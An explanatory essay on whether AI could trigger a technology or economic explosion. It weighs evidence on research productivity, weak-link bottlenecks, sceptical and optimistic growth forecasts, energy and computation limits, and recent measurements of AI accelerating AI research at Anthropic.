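The earlier acceleration shows that today's growth rate isn't fixed, since the rate has changed enormously before. As for a ceiling, we can infer only that, if one exists, it is higher than the present level.

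Roodman added natural resources to his simulated economy, which sunlight slowly replenishes and production uses up. Output stays nearly flat for a long time and then takes off, much as it did in the version without resources, but this time the boom exhausts the resources and output crashes. Ten thousand years of accelerating growth are therefore compatible with either a continued boom or a crash.

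## What could slow progress before physical limits are reached?

A technology explosion could stall while energy and materials were still plentiful. New ideas might become too hard to find, a few jobs that machines can't do might hold up everything else, or inventors might have to wait for experiments, builders and regulators. All of these slow progress today, but people disagree about how much they would still matter once AI could do most of the work.

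### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the rate of progress in several fields by the number of researchers working on it. They call the result *research productivity*. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. But by 2014 it took 18 times as many researchers to keep up that pace. They found falls in other fields too:

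| Field | Rate of progress | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Steady, about 35% a year | 18-fold |
| US crop yields, 1969–2009 | Steady, about 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold, depending on the crop |
| Cancer and heart disease | Measured in years of life saved | 1.2-fold to 25-fold, depending on the disease |
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | Slowing | More than 20-fold |

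Across the whole economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth steady.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that these results depend on what counts as one idea. For the same historical growth in transistor counts, researchers became 18 times less productive if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, but about 64,000 times more productive if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Productivity rises under the second definition because chips were gaining transistors over a million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971.

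The unit of progress also differs between fields. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved instead of percentages, because life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years. Guzey and colleagues point out that if you choose the unit that makes past progress look steady, research productivity has to fall wherever the number of researchers rises.

That is a good reason not to compare the medical figures with the others. But percentages are the right unit for forecasting growth, because the question is whether a steady research effort can keep technology growing at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Their figures show that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, but don't establish that scientists are running out of new ideas.

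Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to count ideas more directly by following the patents of all US firms over 45 years. They found that the average number of patents per unit of research had risen. Firms' growth had weakened, but only the part that patents don't explain. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which describes an earlier version of the study, reports that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. (A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.) The article attributes the weaker growth to markets, because the most productive firms now take less business from the others than they used to.

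Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because some are worth far more than others. The stock market value of the average patent has also fallen. Asterisk takes this as a sign that markets reward inventors less, but we would also expect it if inventions were getting less useful. If Fort and colleagues are right, automated researchers could keep inventing at the same rate, but obstacles in the market might leave many of their inventions unused.

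Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an explosion either, because an explosion depends on whether the returns to research, r, are above 1. Here r is the number of times output doubles each time research effort doubles. Chips are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors doubled more than 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. For the whole economy, research effort that doubles every 13 years and produces 2% growth implies an r of only about 0.4. Diminishing returns are therefore a much stronger argument against an explosion in technology generally than against one in computing.

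VoxEU's *Ideas aren't running out, they are getting more expensive to find* says that we can hope for a singularity, but that history is a safer guide. It argues from history that progress needs large increases in research effort. But automated researchers would provide exactly those increases.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that playing a string quartet still takes four people as long as it did in Beethoven's day, while factory workers produce many times more than they did then. Musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with other people's, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. As factory goods get cheaper, they take up a smaller share of spending, and the economy's overall growth increasingly depends on the activities that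 barely improve.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. To see how it works, suppose that an economy needs two equally important kinds of task. If it does an amount A of one and B of the other, its output is

Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B).

Both amounts start at 1, and then machines improve A while B stays the same:

| A | Output | Share of spending that goes to B |
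|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% |
| Infinite | 2 | 100% |

The first doubling of A raises output by a third. After that, even infinite improvement can't raise it by more than another half.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks like B "weak links". The strength of the effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is 0 if the tasks must always go together in fixed proportions, and 0.5 in the example above. At 1 or more, there is no ceiling. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

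(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so with the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. They assume that all the work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of the economy. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by a little under a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 50%, and with 0.75, output would more than triple. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the elasticity, which is hard to measure for an economy with advanced AI because nobody has seen one.

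These examples also assume that the people machines replace don't take up other work. Suppose that people do 20 equally important tasks, and machines become infinitely good at 19 of them. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises 3.6-fold if nobody changes jobs, and 72-fold if everyone moves to the last task and does it equally well. (Binder's figure of 20-fold comes from the same calculation when tasks can't substitute for each other at all.) Retraining on that scale would be slow and incomplete, so the actual increase would probably be between these two figures. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts do allow workers to move.

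They also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks, since weak links would soon have limited the gains from better machines for tasks already automated.

The data behind this estimate are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT had overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points. The general lesson about weak links would still hold, but the forecasts Jones and Tonetti base on it would be much less reliable.

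### What if the last weak links are physical?

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) considers an economy where the remaining human work is physical. Bara starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which computers eventually take over all essential work and labour's share of income falls towards zero. He adds *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that skills people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, often need far more computing power than skills they find hard, such as mathematics.

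People will keep doing an essential physical task if machines can never do it, or if computing power stops growing before there is enough to replace them. In Bara's main example, workers keep a fixed share of income however rich the economy gets.

This example is much more encouraging about growth than the weak-link examples because, with an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling. If cognitive and physical work are equally important, computing power grows by 20% a year, and the number and productivity of physical workers stay the same, output grows by 10% a year. Physical work halves the growth rate without stopping growth, so the paper is stronger evidence about who would earn the income than about whether an explosion would stall.

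### Does full automation remove the bottleneck?

The main reply to the weak-link argument is that it fails once machines can do every task. Jones and Tonetti accept this. In their model, growth explodes if machines eventually take over every task. But if people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

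Before that happens, the speed of automation matters more. Jones and Tonetti consider two cases:

- If machines keep improving as they have across US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. Whether people keep those last few tasks makes almost no visible difference for the next 75 years.
- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth is nearly 10% a year by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

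Even the second case is slow compared with forecasts of an explosion within a few years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation sooner than they allow.

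Another limitation of their model is the simplifying assumption that automation proceeds the same way in research as in the rest of the economy. Their examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include running a kindergarten, comforting a confused patient with dementia and playing professional sport. These jobs could limit total output, but they don't slow the design of a better chip or drug. If AI automated research long before it automated care, technology could advance much faster than GDP.

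Sceptics can answer that research has weak links of its own. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers can invert matrices (a standard mathematical operation) extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observed that Intel has long used faster chips to design still faster ones without setting off an explosion. Intel's example shows that a feedback loop isn't enough by itself to cause an explosion, but the loop always included human engineers, so it leaves open what would happen if machines did the whole job.

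Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. A hospital needs many things to go right before it can cure a patient, but someone using AI to attack the financial system might need to break only one part of it. Slow economic growth therefore wouldn't prove that AI was safe.

### Experiments, construction and adoption

Some delays would remain even if AI did all the thinking. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within about two days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. US regulators authorised it that December, after researchers had given it to thousands of volunteers and waited to see who fell ill. A superhuman designer could have saved about two days at most, unless it had also found a way to shorten or replace the trials.

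But the wait was short for a vaccine, because governments paid for factories in advance and companies ran different stages of the work at the same time. More money and urgency can shorten many delays that look fixed. Others are harder to shorten. To learn whether a drug is safe after ten years of use, researchers would need either ten years or a simulation of the body good enough for regulators to trust.

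Delays limit the long-run pace of progress only when each step depends on the result of the last. Different drugs can be tested at the same time, for example. If trials take ten years and companies start ten times as many, people must wait ten years for the extra drugs, but after that ten times as many arrive every year, assuming there are enough volunteers and hospitals for all the trials. When steps do depend on each other, testing time limits growth. If each generation of a technology is twice as good as the last but takes five years to test, progress can't exceed about 15% a year. That would still be seven times as fast as 2% growth, though far short of an explosion within months.

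Construction time could also slow growth. Binder's estimate that an automated economy could double in less than two years already allows for construction delays. So building times may rule out an industrial explosion that takes weeks, but on his figures one could still happen over a decade.

Adoption can take longer than testing or construction. Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the power in American factories until around 1920. Owners had arranged their machines around a central steam engine, so they gained little from electricity until they rebuilt their factories. In a simpler example from Asterisk, farmers don't buy a better seed because they haven't heard of it or don't want to risk a harvest.

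AI could shorten some of these delays by advising buyers and redesigning factories. New companies could also start with the new methods and take customers from the old ones. But if Asterisk is right about markets, this kind of competition has been weakening. Regulation is harder to predict, because governments can speed up approvals or forbid a technology, and a frightening accident could change their minds quickly.

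### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

Many of these doubts come together in the work of the philosopher David Thorstad. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the idea that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Long periods of accelerating growth are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs very good evidence.
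2. Good ideas become harder to find.
3. A single bottleneck can hold back the whole process.
4. Growth will run into physical limits.
5. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only steady, linear gains in what computers can do.

According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad thinks we should give the hypothesis very low credence until its defenders meet this high standard of evidence. He examines the leading philosophical arguments for it and concludes that they fall short.

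I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not supply enough evidence. But growth has accelerated before, which makes another acceleration less extraordinary. A forecast that growth will stay near 2% after machines have taken over research also needs a defence.

Standard growth models already include diminishing returns, and they still predict accelerating growth if AI can replace most human labour. Bottlenecks are a better objection to that prediction, because they cast doubt on whether AI can replace that much labour.

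The fifth reason depends partly on how we measure performance, as in Ord's example of failure rates. A steady rise in a chess rating may be worth little or a great deal, depending on what the extra skill is for.

The most important reply to Thorstad is that many people who fear a technology explosion make a weaker claim than the one he attacks. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate, for example, doesn't require any single AI system to be vastly more intelligent than a person, as long as there are enough systems. They could therefore be right about the pace of technology even if Thorstad is right about superintelligence.

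### How likely do economists think explosive growth is?

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, the economy doubles about every two years and eight months. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments. They also thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but they didn't think anyone could justify high confidence in it.

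Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill later gave figures of 50% to 80% for individual feedback loops. They assumed that AI had already automated the relevant work, and their figures concern AI progress rather than world output, so the figures aren't an update of Davidson's 2021 view.

Sceptical economists have usually forecast growth rates instead of giving odds on an explosion:

| Forecaster | Year | Forecast |
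|---|---|---|
| Daron Acemoglu | 2024 | AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade |
| Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel | 2024 | AI adds 0.7 points a year over the next decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower case | 2026 | Growth of 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster case | 2026 | Growth of nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | 2026 | Growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 |

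Aghion and Bunel used Acemoglu's approach but questioned some of his inputs, and their estimate was at least seven times as high as his. Over ten years, his estimate amounts to a productivity gain of about 1%, and theirs to about 7%. The table uses the March 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's figures, which they call preliminary. In July, Bayesian Investor quoted 13% for the faster case in 2040, so Jones and Tonetti may have raised that figure since March.

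Vinding points out that most long-range projections by economists show growth slowing. When Robin Hanson predicted explosive growth in *The Age of Em*, his fellow economist Bryan Caplan called it "the single craziest claim" in the book. The majority view deserves some weight, but we can learn little about the effects of full automation from projections that leave it out.

Two people can also agree about the economics and still give very different odds of explosive growth. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that full automation would cause it. If one puts the chance of full automation by 2060 at 50% and the other at 10%, their overall estimates will be 30% and 6%. To change each other's minds, they would have to argue about how soon robots will be able to do jobs like rewiring an old house, which economic theory can't predict.

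## Where are the physical limits to growth?

Automating every task would remove the weak links in an economy, but physical limits would remain. The limits in World3 came from mined resources, farmland and pollution, and better technology might raise them. Energy sets a firmer limit, because every activity uses it and nearly all of it becomes heat that the Earth has to radiate into space.

The world uses energy at a rate of about 2 × 10^13 watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. If energy use grows at a constant rate, it reaches any given limit after

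time = ln(limit / present use) / growth rate.

Waste heat would equal 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs if energy use rose to 60 times its present level. At 2.3% annual growth, which multiplies energy use by ten each century, that would take about 180 years (ln 60 ≈ 4.1, and 4.1/0.023 ≈ 180). At 15% growth, it would take about 27 years.

| Limit | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 15% growth |
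|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60 | 180 | 27 |
| Solar panels on all land | 350 | 255 | 39 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 6 °C | 520 | 270 | 42 |
| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 42 °C | 4,300 | 365 | 56 |
| All sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,700 | 395 | 60 |
| The Sun's whole output (3.8 × 10^26 watts) | 19 trillion | 1,330 | 204 |

The time it takes to reach a limit depends on the logarithm of the limit's size, so even a large error in estimating the limit has little effect on the time. A limit ten times as high would take only another 100 years to reach at 2.3% growth, or another 15 at 15%. The growth rate matters much more, since halving it doubles every figure in the last two columns.

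Calculations of when energy use will reach a physical limit have a weak point, which is the assumption that growth stays constant for centuries. In the 1960s the Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko calculated that human heat would rival the energy coming from the Sun in less than 200 years, which implies growth of about 5% a year. But *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that energy use has grown by only 2.1% a year since 1964. At that rate the same calculation now gives about 400 years. The physicist Thomas Murphy calculates similar dates in *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, but doesn't mean them as predictions. He expects energy growth to stop much sooner, probably within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

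### How much waste heat can the Earth take?

Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple model of the Earth's temperature. The planet must radiate as much energy as it receives, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If Q is waste heat, S is absorbed sunlight and the average surface temperature starts at 288 kelvin (15 °C), then

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/S)^(1/4) − 1] °C.

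Waste heat equal to 1% of sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7 °C. Today's waste heat has less than a fiftieth of the effect of human greenhouse gases, so it isn't a reason to worry about current energy use.

The two warming limits in the table also come from Balbi and Lingam. The 6 °C limit is based on ecosystem simulations in which the loss of some species drives others extinct, until biodiversity collapses worldwide. At about 42 °C of warming, so much water would evaporate that the planet could gradually lose its oceans to space. They find that if energy use grew 1% a year, an Earth-like planet would become dangerously hot within roughly 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth, which on Earth was around 1800. Starting from today's energy use, 1% annual growth would cause 6 °C of warming in about 620 years and 42 °C in about 840.

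The model is crude, but it roughly agrees with a detailed climate simulation. For the heat from industry in the United States and western Europe in 2100, the model gives 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation gives 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The model also leaves out the ways warming causes more warming, so the real limits are probably a little closer.

Fusion would not help, because it releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar power is better, since most of the sunlight that hits a panel would have warmed the Earth anyway. In the best case, it adds only 30% as much heat as fusion for the same amount of energy. But sunlight is limited. Murphy's earlier Do the Math post, *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), estimates that panels covering all land at 20% efficiency would supply about 7,000 terawatts, some 350 times what the world uses now. Perfect black panels over all land and ocean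 would supply far more, but in the model above they would also warm the planet by 27 °C.

Another option is to block some sunlight, with particles in the atmosphere or shades in space. Even blocking all of it would offset only an equal amount of heat from human activity, or 6,000 times present energy use. Growth of 2.3% a year would reach that level in about 380 years, and plants would lose the light they need well before then. The only way to keep using more energy is to move industry off the Earth.

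### Does AI bring these limits within decades?

Nachtrieb and Smith, who work at MIT's business school and the rocket company Blue Origin, think AI could raise the growth of energy demand to 15% a year. They claim that this would make millennia of expansion "collapse into decades", but their table supports this only for the nearer limits. At 15% growth, waste heat would boil the oceans in 67 years, compared with 1,000 years at 1% growth, but it would still take 200 years, compared with 3,000, for humanity to need the Sun's whole output.

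Nachtrieb and Smith also apply the 15% growth rate to all energy use, although it comes from the recent growth in AI's electricity use. They put AI's share of the world's electricity at 1.5% in 2024, which seems to cover all data centres. Electricity is about a sixth of all energy, so AI's share of the total was about 0.25%. Starting from that share adds 40 years to each date in the last column, so AI would take about 67 years instead of 27 to produce heat equal to 1% of sunlight. Its energy use would have to grow more than 20,000-fold in that time. Nachtrieb and Smith give reasons why it might not, such as expensive electricity, more efficient computers and a shortage of training data.

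A more serious problem with Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation is that it leaves out waste heat. It shows the world running out of deuterium, the fusion fuel found in seawater, by about 2200. The oceans hold enough to last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, which is longer than the Sun will shine. If energy use grew 15% a year, the supply would last less than 150 years, and people would burn about 15% of it in the final year. The heat released that year would bring the Earth's surface to about 7,000 °C, hotter than the surface of the Sun. To survive, people would have to stop increasing their energy use at the limit Nachtrieb and Smith calculate a few pages earlier, when most of the deuterium would still be in the sea.

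### The minimum energy of computation

AI could also grow by getting more computation out of each joule. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that this has a limit too. Erasing a bit of information turns two possible states of the computer, 0 and 1, into one. That lowers the computer's entropy, so the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much. The computer therefore has to release at least

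kT ln 2

of heat for each bit it erases, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules.

Today's AI chips use roughly 10^−12 joules for each arithmetic operation. If an operation had to erase 1,000 bits, which is only a guess, the physical minimum would be about 300,000 times lower. That is a little less than the six orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow for better chips. If efficiency doubled every two years, chips would reach this minimum in about 36 years. After that, computation could grow only as fast as the energy supply.

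Even so, if such chips used enough power to produce waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, they could perform about 4 × 10^32 operations a second. If a human brain performs 10^24 operations by adulthood, as estimated earlier, that is equivalent to about 30 million brains for every person alive.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that could run all its steps backwards might use less energy. Computing power would still have limits, though more distant ones. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) quotes a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 10^51 operations a second. If computing power kept doubling every two years, it would reach that limit in about 250 years. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could keep up such doublings for more than 600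 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light.

### Why expanding into space isn't enough

Other stars would provide more energy, but people couldn't reach them fast enough to sustain exponential growth. After t years of travel in every direction at the speed of light c, a civilisation could have reached a volume of

(4/3)π(ct)^3.

If stars are spread evenly, its energy supply grows with the cube of time. Doubling the time multiplies the supply by eight, and the percentage growth rate is 3/t. After 100 years the supply would be growing at 3% a year, after 1,000 years at 0.3%, and after 10,000 years at 0.03%. (In our galaxy it would eventually be slower still, because the galaxy is a fairly thin disc.)

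To keep energy use growing by 2.3% a year, the radius of the settled region has to grow by about 0.77% a year. Beyond a radius of 130 light years, the edge would have to move faster than light. At 15% growth, this happens at only 20 light years. By the formula Nachtrieb and Smith use, growth would reach this limit in about 1,790 years at 2.3% and 237 years at 15%. They calculate that growth at 15% would reach it only 33 years after using up the Sun, although they also write that a galaxy-wide civilisation would provide a few centuries of growth at that rate.

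Murphy notes that if energy use kept growing by 2.3% a year, it would match the output of every star in the Milky Way about 1,100 years after it matched the Sun's. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so exponential growth would have to end long before people could use most of those stars.

### More than one world economy for every atom

These calculations are about energy, and an economy might grow without using more of it. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, therefore considers economic output directly. His argument adapts one that Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, had made, and goes as follows:

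1. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year.
2. After 8,200 years it will be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size.
3. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time.
4. So each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's whole world economy.

Karnofsky doesn't say this is strictly impossible, but he thinks we will run out of discoveries and resources long before then. The atom count overstates the atoms available for growth because it uses a high estimate of the galaxy's mass, treats every atom as hydrogen, the lightest kind, and includes atoms too far away to reach in 8,200 years.

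The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Hanson on Econlib (2009) that an economy can become more valuable without using more atoms: "Economics is about value, not matter". He imagined everyone presiding over a simulated utopia that could keep getting better for ever. But the computers running the simulations would need energy, so his reply works only if people can keep getting more value from each joule, with no upper limit.

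### Can value grow without more energy or matter?

Economies have been getting more value from each joule for a long time. According to Murphy, the energy needed for each dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year. But some of that decline came from efficiency gains that can't continue indefinitely. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light.

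Murphy therefore asks what would happen if physical production stopped growing but the rest of the economy didn't. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy when they reach their limit. If the whole economy keeps growing tenfold each century, their share will fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free compared with people's incomes. He thinks that is absurd, because one person could then buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that if physical goods can't fall below some share of the economy, the rest of the economy must stop growing too.

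The economist Noah Smith, writing on Noahpinion, accepts the energy limits but rejects this step. He points out that air is essential and limited, yet it is free and nobody has bought it all up. This is a good answer to the claim that essential things can't be cheap, but air is free because there is more than enough for everyone. That wouldn't be true of energy once the supply had reached its limit and every simulated utopia could use more.

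A better objection to Murphy's argument is that growth can continue even if physical goods never fall below a fixed share of spending. In Nordhaus's model, natural resources always receive a tenth of all income, yet better technology keeps raising output. Suppose people always spend a quarter of their income on a fixed supply of physical goods and the rest on virtual ones, which get 2.3% better each year for the same price. Total output still grows, though by about 1.7% a year instead of 2.3%.

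Murphy would be right if virtual goods were a poor substitute for physical ones (an elasticity of substitution below 1), because limited supplies of food and energy would then limit growth in the whole economy. People in rich countries spend a much smaller share of their income on food than their ancestors did, which counts against a fixed minimum share for any one necessity. But this is only weak evidence about whether virtual goods could replace physical ones for thousands of years.

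Even with perfect substitutes, people would have to keep finding things that are worth more for growth to continue. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky (2021) generously assumes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output. He then imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a full year of such seconds. By his calculation, 2% growth would reach that much value in 9,150 years. (He uses ten times too many seconds in a year, and correcting this makes the date about a century earlier.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people's years would have to be worth about 20 billion times as much.

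Karnofsky concedes that this doesn't prove endless growth impossible. The argument also depends on what 2% growth means. Statisticians measure growth by comparing each year's goods with those of a year or so earlier and multiplying the results together. A chain of 8,200 such comparisons could produce a factor of 10^70 even if nobody at the end thought their life was 10^70 times as good as ours. Karnofsky sets this possibility aside by assuming that growth is a real increase in everything valuable. This is a fair reply to people who say value itself can grow forever, but it means he hasn't ruled out endless growth in GDP as statisticians record it.

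Value itself probably has a limit. According to modern physics, a region of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information, so its contents can be arranged in only a finite number of ways. If what people value depends on how things are arranged, then one arrangement is at least as good as all the others, and nobody can improve on it without more space or energy. Nobody knows how good that arrangement would be, because physics doesn't measure value. Smith suggests that growth might end earlier and more pleasantly if people learned to change their desires until they were satisfied with what they had.

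### How much room is left for an explosion?

Exponential growth in energy use and computation must therefore end, and growth in value almost certainly must too. But there is room for a great deal of growth first. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take perhaps 10,000 times as much research effort. If chips can become 300,000 times as efficient, AI could supply that effort without using more energy than it does now.

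An industrial explosion has less room to grow. If the economy doubled every year, as in Binder's estimate for full automation, and energy use doubled with it, waste heat would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight after about six years and would have warmed the Earth by nearly 12 °C after ten. For growth to continue much longer, the machines would have to use less energy per unit of output or move into space. A thousandfold increase in production might therefore be physically possible, but very dangerous if it all happened on the Earth's surface.

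Faster growth also reaches its limits sooner. Karnofsky calculates that an economy that doubled every year would hit the limit set by the number of atoms in the galaxy within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would hit it within 20 years. An explosion would therefore have to be brief, but it could still transform the world.

Karnofsky also thinks these limits should make people take an explosion more seriously. Since today's growth can't last, it must eventually speed up, fade or collapse. That is true, but a limit 8,200 years away is no reason to expect any of these outcomes in the next century.

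## Is AI already speeding up technological progress?

AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research. In November 2026 outside investigators estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. There is much less evidence of faster progress in the rest of technology, and hardly any in economic statistics.

People who expect an explosion would predict this pattern for its early stages. Sceptics would predict it too, from a useful tool that speeds up some tasks and then runs into bottlenecks. The two views differ more clearly about what should happen next:

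| Indicator | Would favour an explosion | Would favour a plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | AI does nearly all of it, including choosing what to study | The share stalls because people keep the hardest tasks |
| Speed-up of AI research | The pace keeps rising even if staff and chips stop growing | The pace jumps once, then levels off or falls |
| Returns to research | Each gain in AI ability leads to a further gain at least as large | Each gain leads to a smaller one |
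| Output outside software | New drugs, materials and machines arrive faster | More code and papers, but few extra products |
| Productivity and growth statistics | World growth climbs well above its recent 3% to 4% a year | World growth stays where it is |
| Energy and chip supply | Supply keeps growing fast, or AI needs less of it to improve | Supply slows, and AI progress slows with it |

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, may not reflect how much real research AI has taken over. It also proposes tracking the share of AI companies' research spending that goes on capital.

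### What AI systems can do

METR's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, about the most METR could measure. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, say the horizon doubles every seven months, which is slower than METR's own figure of every 131 days since 2023.

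The S-curve fitted to METR's data earlier in 2026 projected a plateau soon, but none has appeared so far. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that public models are still improving quickly at skills that matter for AI research. They also say these skills are getting harder to measure.

The horizon has weaknesses besides running out of long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the tasks are mostly software engineering, where success is easy to check. It adds that the horizon for succeeding 80% of the time is always much shorter than the usual 50% horizon. If an AI's 50% horizon were two days, a manager who gave it two-day tasks would have to throw away about half the results.

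The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep rising after a single test has become too easy. But it still measures only performance on tests, and companies choose which models outsiders can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), the blogger thezvi concedes that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

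### How much faster is AI research going?

Anthropic publishes an estimate of the share of its AI research done by AI, using a method described in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

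Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

Even if we knew exactly what share of the work AI did, we wouldn't know how much faster research was going. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. The robot may pick a large share of the apples, but the harvest may still take nearly as long because people have to pick the high ones.

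METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures the pace of AI development, using employee interviews and about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for at least half of the 90% increase, AI alone has made development at least 1.45 times as fast.

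This surprised many people who follow the subject closely. In September Anthropic had still found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a comment published by Hyperdimensional, a member of the AI Futures Project, which expects an intelligence explosion, had called the speed-up modest, at under 50%.

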